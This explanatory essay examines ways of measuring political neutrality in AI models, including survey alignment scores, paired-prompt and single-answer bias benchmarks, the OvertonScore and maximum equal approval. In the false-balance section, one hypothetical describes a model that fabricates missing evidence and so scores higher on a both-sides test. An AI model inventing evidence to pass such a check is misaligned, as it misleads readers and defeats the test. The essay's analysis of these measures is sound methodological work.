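Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce the correlations between people's opinions. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and tried to make a small model answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They either instructed the model to imitate a group or trained it on Reddit posts from that group. Training brought the answers to individual questions closer to the survey. Instructions did slightly better at reproducing the correlations between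 answers, but neither method came close to the human pattern.

The study compared groups' average answers rather than individuals' sets of answers, so it doesn't directly show a model producing an impossible combination of positions. It does show that scores on separate questions can improve without the connections between the answers becoming more realistic.

A model can also match the population's overall opinions while assigning them to the wrong people. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, one of two equal-sized groups favours an option by 80% to 20%, and the other opposes it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the 50–50 total exactly. This matters if a model adjusts its answers to who appears to be asking, because a conservative and a progressive could each get the other's views while the total still matched.

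da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, found errors of this kind in real models. They asked models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra, to answer four World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, age, sex, education and so on. For each group, they computed the same kind of alignment score. They also checked whether the groups that resembled each other in the survey resembled each other in the model's answers, where 1 would be a perfect correspondence and 0 none. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median alignment score was about 0.83, but the median for resemblance between groups was only about 0.06. By the first number these models look quite representative, although they have almost no idea who thinks what.

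### Which public, when, and in what words

A model's answers can be representative of one country and unrepresentative of another, so anyone who wants a model to match the public has to choose which public. That choice can change the result as much as the choice of model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which models came closest to the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and were furthest from Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

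No model can match everyone's opinions. When Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns, for example, a model cannot score perfectly on agreement with both parties.

Using the whole world as the reference still requires a choice about how to weight it. Counting every person equally gives China and India more than a third of the total weight, while counting every country equally gives Iceland as much weight as India. Researchers make such choices even when they aren't trying to define neutrality. For example, da Silva and colleagues give every demographic group equal weight, whatever its size, when they compute the centre of opinion in their survey data.

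A company might prefer to match its own users, because they read the answers. In the example of the proposed car ban, 85% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans support it. If a chatbot had three Democratic users for every Republican one, support among its users would be 70%, compared with 60% among the public. A model that matched its users would therefore give more yes answers than one that matched the public. It might also attract more users who agree with those answers, which would give the company a reason to move it further in the same direction.

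Another option is to match the model to voters, because elections give their choices an authority that survey answers don't have. But this leaves out children, most foreign residents and eligible adults who don't vote, all of whom may use the model. Matching all residents would count these people's opinions, even though the law excludes some of them from political decisions.

The date of the opinion data matters because opinions change. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used the question set that Santurkar's team published in March 2023, so its 2026 comparison is with public opinion from at least three years earlier. That gap may be harmless for a question about religious belief, but not for one about a president's approval rating. If the public moves left while a model's answers stay the same, the model's measured skew moves right. A developer who wanted a constant score would have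 to keep changing the model's answers.

Wording affects the public's answers as well as the model's. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers depend on how specific a question is, and that members of this panel have sometimes given answers they thought would look good. The number of options can also change the score. Suppose the four-point question above offered only "agree" and "disagree", and nobody switched sides. The public would then split 55% to 45%. The coin-tossing model's score would rise from 0.767 to 0.950 and the median model's would fall from 0.733 to 0.550, widening the gap between them from 0.03 to 0.40.

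### Why the midpoint of a quiz is no better

These difficulties can be a reason to measure skew from the midpoint of a political quiz instead. The midpoint isn't necessarily neutral, but it doesn't depend on a population or shift when opinion changes. This makes it useful for tracking a model over time, since any change in the model's score must come from the model or the test conditions.

Suppose 90% of people disagree with a quiz item proposing that the government abolish public schools, and the quiz scores agreement as right-wing. A model that agrees half the time scores zero on this item, but it agrees 40 points more often than the public does. By the quiz's standard, the public leans left. The quiz's writers could move the public's score further left by adding ten more proposals like this one, or move it back to the right by adding ten unpopular left-wing proposals. How a score of zero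 compares with public opinion therefore depends on which proposals the writers include.

Using the midpoint also means assuming that the questions belong on a common scale, but many people combine views from the left and the right. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research finding that fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views.

Some studies use a midpoint even when their main comparison is with people. The Swiss questionnaire in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* had four answers, scored 0, 25, 75 and 100. When a model gave an unusable answer, the study recorded it as 50, a "neutral midpoint" that none of the politicians could have chosen. The choice of 50 made little difference, because the models stayed left of the parliament's centre whatever value the study used for these answers.

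A quiz writer could defend the midpoint as neutral by arguing that the questions fairly cover the reasonable positions and that zero lies halfway between them. That defence depends on a judgement about which positions are reasonable, rather than on the arithmetic of the scale. Measuring neutrality against a population at least lets researchers check what its members think.

### The democratic case and its limits

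The best argument for population match is that nobody has special standing to settle a contested question for everyone else. Experts can correct factual mistakes, but they have no comparable authority over how much liberty to give up for safety. If a model's answers follow the public's, a developer, a philosopher or a small group of paid raters can't exclude opinions they dislike.

Some evidence supports this worry. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. These groups resemble the workers whom OpenAI had described as rating its models' answers, who were young and mostly college-educated, with almost none 65 or older. The researchers don't claim that the raters caused the lean, partly because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who worked on its commercial systems.

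Competition between companies may not help much either. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, 19 leading models from different families had an average agreement score of 92.3 out of 100 with one another on the Swiss questionnaire, compared with 88.6 for politicians from the same party. If most assistants give the same answers, users can't get a different view by switching products, so the source of those answers matters more.

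The most common objection is that majorities can be unjust. A model that matched majority opinion in 1950s America would have opposed interracial marriage nearly every time. Matching the distribution of opinion would have been only slightly better, since the model would still have voiced each prejudice as often as people held it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first restricting the model to reasonable answers, but this gives whoever decides what is reasonable some of the veto that matching the population was supposed to remove. Theories of public reason address the further question of how far majorities may decide such matters at all.

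Majorities can also be misinformed, and a survey counts mistaken answers the same as informed ones. A defender of this standard could instead use the opinions people would have if they knew the facts, but ordinary surveys don't record those. Someone would have to choose the facts and predict how they would affect people's opinions, so the standard would no longer be simply what the public thinks.

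The democratic argument also treats a survey too much like an election. A vote gives a government authority to act when everyone has to live with a single decision. People who answer a Pew questionnaire haven't agreed to decide what a chatbot tells other people. A chatbot also usually doesn't need to impose one answer on everyone, because it can explain the disagreement or help each user argue for their own side.

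Another problem is that each user sees one answer rather than the distribution. If the users in the car-ban example resemble the public, they agree with Model A's answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for Model B, which always says yes. Model A therefore matches public opinion across many conversations but gives more users an answer they disagree with, and which answer each user gets is a matter of chance.

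One argument for Model A is that its answers leave the overall balance of opinion roughly as it was, even if they push some individuals at random. This is a reason to care about the distribution, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to think through the car ban. The model would be more useful to that person if it reported public opinion instead of imitating it, by saying that the public is split 60–40 and explaining why.

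Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching a distribution for tasks such as simulating a population or trying out a survey, but say that random variation is unwelcome when a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled. Santurkar and colleagues call their measure a "probe" and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately.

The alignment score measures representation, or how closely a model's answers to certain questions resemble those of a particular group at a particular time. Anyone who calls a high-scoring model neutral must also assume that a model favours no side of a contested question if it gives each answer as often as that group does. For the median version, the assumption is that the group's middle answer favours no side. Either way, they must defend the choice of group and explain why a view's popularity should determine how often a model expresses it. People who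 think a minority's argument deserves as full a hearing as the majority's will reject that assumption, however accurate the survey.

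## Neutrality as balanced presentation

Balanced presentation is meant to give a minority's argument as full a hearing as the majority's. Developers now publish scores for it, but "balanced" can mean that a model handles two opposing requests equally well, that it gives both sides within one answer, or that it includes every reasonable view people hold. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

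Anthropic and OpenAI both test their own models, and each uses one of its own models as the grader. Two outside tests rely mainly on people. The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) had chatbots answer political questions in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter coded the answers. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025) bases its measure, the OvertonScore, on whether Americans said they found their own views in the models' answers.

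| Test | What the grader judges | Grader | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether answers to two opposing requests are equally good | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 to 100%, higher is better |
| OpenAI | Five kinds of bias in a single answer | GPT-5 thinking | 0 to 1, lower is better |
| Schaul | Whether a short answer argues left, right or both | A reporter | Percentage of answers of each kind |
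| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Whether people who hold a view find it in the answer | 1,208 Americans | 0 to 1, higher is better |

### Two requests compared

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. A grader reads both answers and judges whether they match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points gets a low score.

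In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic describes the top four as similar. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives newer Claude models April 2026 scores in the same range, with 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. With so many models close to the maximum, the test can still identify a poor performer but can hardly rank the good ones.

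The comparison was not quite like for like because the models ran with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's, which includes an instruction to be even-handed. Grok and Llama ran with their own developers' prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result. Gemini still came first, so the setup did not put Claude ahead of every other model, but GPT-5's 89% might have been higher with ChatGPT's usual instructions.

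A high score also doesn't mean that either answer is balanced. A model that writes two equally one-sided essays, one for each side, would get a perfect score. Anthropic therefore reports separately how often the answers acknowledge opposing views, and those figures are much lower: 46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4, with the other two models no higher. (Its third measure counts refusals.) A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay, and someone who asks for one may not want counterarguments.

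### One answer at a time

OpenAI's evaluation grades each answer separately. It uses about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". The grader checks for opinions, one-sided coverage and refusals, which the company counts as bias, and for two faults of tone: dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes, and amplifying the user's political language. It then combines all five into one number.

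OpenAI reports that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The score doesn't show which way a model leans, so a model that always leaned left could score the same as one that always leaned right. Zero isn't a realistic target, because even the answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above it.

Emotionally charged liberal prompts shifted the answers more than any others, including charged conservative ones. That could be a property of the models, but the published liberal and conservative examples aren't parallel. On immigration, the mildly liberal prompt asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Only the liberal prompt asks the model to explain the other side's motives. If the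 charged prompts differ in similar ways, their wording may account for some of the asymmetry.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. OpenAI says the low rate partly reflects how rarely people send politically slanted questions.

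Schaul, a reporter, ran a simpler test in June 2026 of which sides an answer argues for. The questions came from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and covered topics such as the electoral college, healthcare and the death penalty. Schaul marked phrases that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position, then put each answer into one of three categories.

| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only |
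|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Business Today reported this breakdown, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identified the model versions. The Decoder's article also reports that 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were left-only, as were 50% of the answers from Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative.

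These percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would make each answer worth about three percentage points. GPT-5.5 would then have given roughly 24 left-only answers and Gemini two, which is a large difference. But the finding that Grok leans left would be based on about 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, so reclassifying one answer from left to right would produce a tie.

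The word limit makes balance harder, because two arguments take more room than one, but still possible. On the car ban from the earlier example, a model could write: "Supporters say banning cars would cut pollution and make the centre safer. Opponents say it would hurt shops and make life harder for people who need to drive." That is 28 words, and Gemini managed something similar on nearly every question. The limit leaves no room for evidence or for a compromise such as a weekend ban.

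When answers had to be very short, GPT-5.5 mostly kept a conclusion, while Gemini mostly kept the disagreement. This difference is real, but it doesn't show what either model would write in 300 words. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude normally has more space for context, while Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Schaul checked for chance variation by asking each question five times. A small OpenAI model, which agreed with the reporter's coding in 98% of cases, coded the answers, and the proportions stayed fairly stable. Running the same questions with limits of 30, 100 and 300 words would be a simple way to measure how much the limit matters.

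Putting this test next to Anthropic's shows how much depends on the meaning of "balanced".

| Developer | Models (2025, 2026) | Even-handed across a pair, 2025 | Acknowledges opposing views, 2025 | Both sides in 30 words, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 31% or less | 93% |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4.3 | 96% | 34% | 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 46% | 57% |
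| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | 89% | 31% or less | 17% |

The models changed between the two tests, so the rows don't compare a single system with itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7. Still, Grok can be nearly perfect on one measure and mostly one-sided on another without contradiction, because it may argue either side equally well on request but pick a side when nobody requests one. The same difference between the tasks probably explains why Google's figure is low for acknowledging opposing views and very high in the Post's test.

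### How many of the public's views an answer covers

Left and right are only two positions. Sorensen and colleagues' standard of including every answer in the Overton window, also known as *Overton pluralism*, allows for any number, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned it into a score. For each question:

**coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer / all viewpoints found**

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all questions. A score of 1 would mean that everyone's viewpoint is represented every time.

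To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 people chosen to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of the 60 questions in their own words and then voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. Participants also read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group holding that viewpoint gives it an average rating of at least 4.

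One question was whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found three groups among the 60 people who answered it. They also calculated a weighted score, in which each group counts in proportion to its size.

| Answer | Strict rules (49 people) | Regulate, but balance the economic impact (3 people) | No regulation needed (8 people) | Unweighted | Weighted |
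|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini argues for strict rules | Covered | – | – | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick recommends a balanced approach | – | Covered | – | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Hypothetical answer that sets out all three views | Covered | Covered | Covered | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama's answer sounds balanced, but it recommends a compromise, and only the three people who wanted that compromise felt represented. A two-sided coding might well count the answer as presenting arguments from both sides. The weighted score has the opposite weakness. It gives 0.82 to an answer that argues for a single position, because most people in the sample hold it.

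The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42 across all 60 questions, adjusted for question difficulty. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight represented it raises the score only to 0.69. Developers have since replaced these models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the method matters more now than the ranking.

The ranking changed with the topic. On 15 political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last. On 45 questions about work, family, religion and other values, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

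The groups are also small. About 60 people answered each question, and on the political questions the algorithm found an average of 9.6 groups, or about six people per group. In a group of three, ratings of 4, 4 and 4 count as coverage but 4, 4 and 3 don't. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that the models' rankings stay stable when the threshold changes, which supports the choice of 4 but doesn't address the small group sizes.

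### Does covering more views make a model look biased?

The 15 political questions came from the same Dartmouth and Stanford research that the Post drew on. People in that research had already rated how slanted the models' answers seemed, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare coverage with perceived slant. Models with slant scores closer to zero tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of -0.41). They describe this as a potential trade-off between neutrality and pluralism.

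The correlation in the original paper comes from only seven models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.89 to +0.50. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trade-off, with none, or with a moderate relationship in the opposite direction. The paper also reports a Kendall correlation of -0.24, which means that the more neutral-looking model had lower coverage in 13 of the 21 possible pairs and higher coverage in 8. One model, o4-mini, may account for much of the pattern, since it had the highest coverage and ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier research.

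If the relationship is real, it has two possible explanations. The researchers suggest that a generic centrist answer seems neutral but leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes several views may seem biased. But an openly left-wing answer could also produce high coverage. With nine or ten groups per question, several will probably be on the same side, and an answer that argues firmly for that side might satisfy all of them, while a hedged answer might get a 3 from every group and cover none of them. A high score would then come from one-sidedness, the opposite of what Overton pluralism is supposed to reward. Checking whether the groups that o4-mini covers disagree with each other would help distinguish the two explanations.

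The difference matters to developers because, if the researchers' explanation is right, a company that trains its model to look less slanted may also be removing minority views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite Meta's statement that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Llama 4 had lower coverage than Llama 3.3 on both sets of questions, though the differences were small enough to be noise.

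*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites the correlation as "proving" that pluralism can't be reduced to producing safe, centrist outputs. The distinction is right, but seven data points don't prove it. Llama's answer on carbon emissions illustrates the distinction better, because recommending a compromise is plainly different from describing three positions.

### When a model does the grading

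Model graders are cheap and fairly consistent. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of its even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. The average even-handedness score across the six models was about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. So 92% agreement is a real improvement on chance, while 85% may not be much of one. Graders could also agree because they make the same mistakes on the same pairs, for example if they have both learned to treat one side's favourite arguments as more serious.

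Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check with GPT-5 as grader on 250 prompts, in which the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair counts as equal treatment depends on the standard, and the graders had in effect applied different ones.

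Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace their human raters. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between its scores and the human ones, but they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time and kept them for the other seven, so most of each ranking was still human. Comparing the paper's eight predicted scores directly with the eight human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from second lowest in the human ranking to highest in Gemini's. Gemini's predictions may be useful for tracking successive versions of a single model, but on this evidence they are a poor substitute for human ratings when ranking different models.

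### Unequal arguments and missing positions

Suppose a model writes two paragraphs for the car ban and two of the same length against it. The first two discuss air pollution and road deaths. The others say that people enjoy driving and that the centre has always had cars. A reader new to the subject would conclude that opponents had no serious case. The Post's coding would record that the answer presented both sides, and would do so even if the model gave one side 25 words and the other five.

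Anthropic's grader is meant to detect this, since it compares depth and evidence as well as engagement. Anthropic also wants Claude to pass what it calls the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. But a model judges whether the case against the car ban is good, without input from people on either side. If the best arguments are outside the model's knowledge, it won't detect that they are missing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues do ask the people concerned, but only whether the answer represents their perspective, not whether it argues for it well.

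Paired prompts and left-right coding also leave out positions that belong to neither pole. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints among their participants on whether to tighten gun control or protect gun rights. Wu and Bodhwani give three options for car-free streets: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. Someone who uses a wheelchair might care far more about the exemptions than about whether the streets expand. A model that never mentions exemptions could still get a perfect score for balance between supporters and opponents.

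Someone has to choose the positions that each test covers. OpenAI took its topics from the main US parties' platforms and from prominent cultural issues such as parenting, so a view that neither party holds is unlikely to appear. In the Post's test, a reporter decided what counted as left and right. Participants' votes determined the groups behind the OvertonScore. This is probably the most open of these methods, but all the participants were English-speaking Americans, and the early ones voted on statements from a pilot study. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that takes its opinions from real online discussions but has a model decide which ones an answer expresses.

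The list matters more once developers train models on it. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering as many of the listed perspectives as possible. A language model wrote the original perspectives, and people reviewed them. When a situation had fewer than five distinct perspectives, the researchers had a model add enough to reach five. But people may hold only two or three different views on some situations. A model trained this way learns to produce about as many perspectives as the list contains, whether or not people disagree in that many ways. More generally, Wu and Bodhwani point out that a diverse response can still include views that the relevant population doesn't support.

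*POW* (2025) measures the range of positions that a model is willing to argue for, which it calls the model's own Overton window. Most of the models it tested could or would argue for positions further left and more liberal than their default, but not for authoritarian positions or ones that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. A company's choice of pairs could hide a gap like this. If every pair set a mainstream Democratic position against a mainstream Republican one, a model that can't make the libertarian case would not score any lower.

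### False balance

The Post asked six models whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy, The Decoder reports. A both-sides score would rank Gemini's answer as the best of the six, above every answer that argued only against conquest.

Few people would accept a definition of neutrality that requires arguing for conquest. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that asking for both sides therefore treats facts and basic rights as matters of opinion. This false-balance objection also applies to left-wing errors, such as the claim that genetically modified food is unsafe to eat.

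Accurate answers can therefore look like political lean. In a hypothetical paired-prompt test with 100 pairs, one side's case depends on a false claim in ten of them. Eight of these claims are popular on the right and two on the left. A model that uses only true claims writes a weaker essay for the side that lacks evidence, so it scores 90% and appears to favour the left in eight pairs and the right in two. A model that fabricates the missing evidence scores 100%. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate, but none of the three measures in its test checks whether the answers are true.

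If the test had contained eight left-wing falsehoods and two right-wing ones, the same honest model would have appeared to lean right. So accuracy can explain a left lean only if the questions contain more right-wing falsehoods than left-wing ones, and anyone offering that explanation has to show that they do. Accuracy explains little of the Post's results for GPT-5.5, which endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer healthcare and electing the president by popular vote. Facts are relevant to all three positions, but none of them is simply true or false.

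### Due weight

Editors faced this problem long before chatbots, and they usually take balance to mean due weight rather than equal weight. Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, a view's share of an article depends on its prominence in reliable published sources, not its popularity with the public, and a tiny minority's view may get no space. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, requires "due impartiality" on matters of political controversy. Its code defines "due" as appropriate to the subject and the programme, and says broadcasters don't have to divide time equally among all views.

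Due weight works in easy cases, since it doesn't require a chatbot to present conquest or a flat Earth favorably. It works less well as a scoring rule, because someone has to decide how much weight each view deserves.

The car ban shows the difficulty. Sixty percent of the public support it. Suppose 80% of published work on city traffic also favours it, and a model has 300 words to present the issue.

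| Rule for dividing the answer | Words for the ban | Words against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 150 | 150 |
| In proportion to public opinion | 180 | 120 |
| In proportion to published work | 240 | 60 |

A grader who follows one of these rules will call answers written under the other two slanted. Weighting views by public opinion has the same difficulties as population match, including the choice of public and the possibility of an unjust majority. The weighted OvertonScore shares this problem, which is why a one-sided answer on carbon emissions can score 0.82. Weighting by published work is a better guide to how much a ban would reduce pollution. But much of the disagreement is about whether quieter streets are worth a longer journey to the shops, and traffic researchers have no special authority on that. Giving views equal space avoids both problems but reintroduces false balance.

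Balanced presentation could mean using published work for the factual parts of a question and giving opposing views equal space on the rest. A good editor probably does something close to this, but people often disagree about which parts are factual.

The existing tests already contain judgements of this kind, mostly in a single word. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are multiple "legitimate" viewpoints. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for "most" viewpoints. Someone at each company, or the grading model, has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate and which ones "most" leaves out. The numerical score depends on that decision, though it was attractive partly because it seemed to measure fairness without one. A reader who sees only "94%" can't tell what was decided.

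Companies can at least make these choices public. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone who thinks a pair sets a sound position against a false one can remove it and rerun the test. If removing a few disputed pairs changes the score a lot, the debate should be about those pairs.

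## Neutrality as equal approval from opposing sides

The people who disagree about an issue could decide whether an answer is fair, instead of a company, a reporter or a model. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that a model should answer a controversial question so that the same percentage of people on each side would say the answer fairly includes their view, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this *maximum equal approval* and describes it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Supporters and opponents of the car ban would have to accept the same text as a fair account of the dispute, but they wouldn't have to agree about the ban itself.

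Mediators stay neutral so that both parties keep trusting them. Stray and colleagues argue for the proposal because they want AI models to earn the same kind of trust, so that opponents can share a source of information rather than each having their own. They claim only that some widely used models should be neutral. Stray also gives the moral reason that people who hold opposing views deserve equal respect, even when their views aren't equally good.

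### How the rule picks an answer

Equal approval can't be enough, because an answer that everybody hates has it too. The rule therefore has two steps. The first throws out any answer that is worse for one side and no better for the other than some alternative. The answers that remain form the *Pareto frontier*. On the frontier, an answer that one side likes more is always one that the other side likes less. The second step picks the answer on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest:

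**maximum-equal-approval answer = the answer y in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|**

Here P is the Pareto frontier, and s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' average approval of answer y, from 0 to 1. One side's approval falls steadily along the frontier while the other's rises, so if answers can vary finely enough, the two are equal at one point. Researchers can't test every possible answer, so they choose among the ones they have tested.

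The averages Stray and colleagues report across 20 issues show why both steps are necessary. "Conservative side" here means the people who take the more conservative position on an issue, whatever they call themselves.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap | Issues on which it is on the frontier (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 1 |
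| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 15 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 17 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 17 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 14 |

Grok's answers have the same gap as the balanced ones, but they fail the first step because both sides like the balanced answers better, by 0.08. GPT's default answers pass that step because the liberal side prefers them to the balanced ones, but they then lose because their gap is larger. Grok's answers also lose to GPT's at the first step. The conservative side approves of the two equally and the liberal side prefers GPT's by 0.11, so replacing GPT's answers with Grok's would shrink the gap only by making liberals less satisfied.

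The averages also make Grok look more even than it was. Approval from whichever side liked Grok's answer less averaged 0.56 across issues, which implies the two sides were about 0.09 apart on a typical issue. Approval was higher among liberals on abortion and affirmative action, for example, and among conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes, so the differences mostly cancelled out. The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.03 for the balanced answers.

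### The PARETO study

These figures come from PARETO, a dataset of 208,152 ratings by 7,434 Americans. Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that depend on values and collected ten prompts for each, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. Nearly all the prompts were adapted from Reddit posts. They then generated eight answers to each prompt, or 1,600 in total. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer that combined the two, with one paragraph of equal length per side. The target for every answer was 150 words or fewer.

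Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", on a five-point scale. The main results use "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On hate speech and school vouchers, the best reached 0.70 with both. Stray and colleagues call these high rates of approval, but 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" (0.50) than to "agree" (0.75). The score is an average rating, not the percentage of people who approved, so 0.60 could mean that everyone was lukewarm or that 60% strongly approved and 40% strongly disapproved. The balanced answers seem closer to the first case. Averaged over all seven statements,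 42% of their ratings were 0.75 or higher, only 4% were 0.25 or lower, and more than half were in between.

The balanced answer was the maximum-equal-approval answer on 12 of the 20 issues, GPT's and Gemini's defaults on three each, and Claude's on two. The winners on particular issues are uncertain because each answer had only about 19 readers. Even after pooling the ten prompts, each kind of answer had roughly 90 readers per side on each issue, so chance alone could produce gaps of several points. The balanced answers' overall lead is more certain because it draws on all 20 issues, but it doesn't show that GPT is better at balance than the other models. Only GPT was instructed to include both sides, and the same instruction might have helped Grok just as much.

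On average, readers' approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an argument for their own side. This matters to a company that worries partisans might leave a balanced model for one that agrees with them. The exceptions to this small average loss were abortion, where approval was 26% lower among conservatives, and moving police funding to social services, where it was 14% lower among liberals. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side, and point out that both sides always got a paragraph. One participant's comment about school vouchers fits this explanation: "There are not two sides of this coin". But part of the drop on abortion might reflect a weak paragraph against abortion.

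The study sorted people by their position on each issue rather than by party, which mattered because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the main left-right division. A test that compared Democrats with Republicans would count a Republican who approves of unions as an opponent of unions, and so misreport what opponents think of the answer.

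### Asking people which way an answer leans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers whose questions the Washington Post reused, asked people about slant instead of approval. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymised answers, producing 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics.

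*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived a milder one in seven companies' models. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, followed by xAI's. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall's own account of the research, reports that Grok was rated the most left-leaning when the researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025.

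The Democrats' ratings are more informative because partisans usually suspect bias against their own side, so Democrats had no obvious motive to call these answers left-leaning. Still, people can recognise that an answer takes the Democratic position without thinking it unfair.

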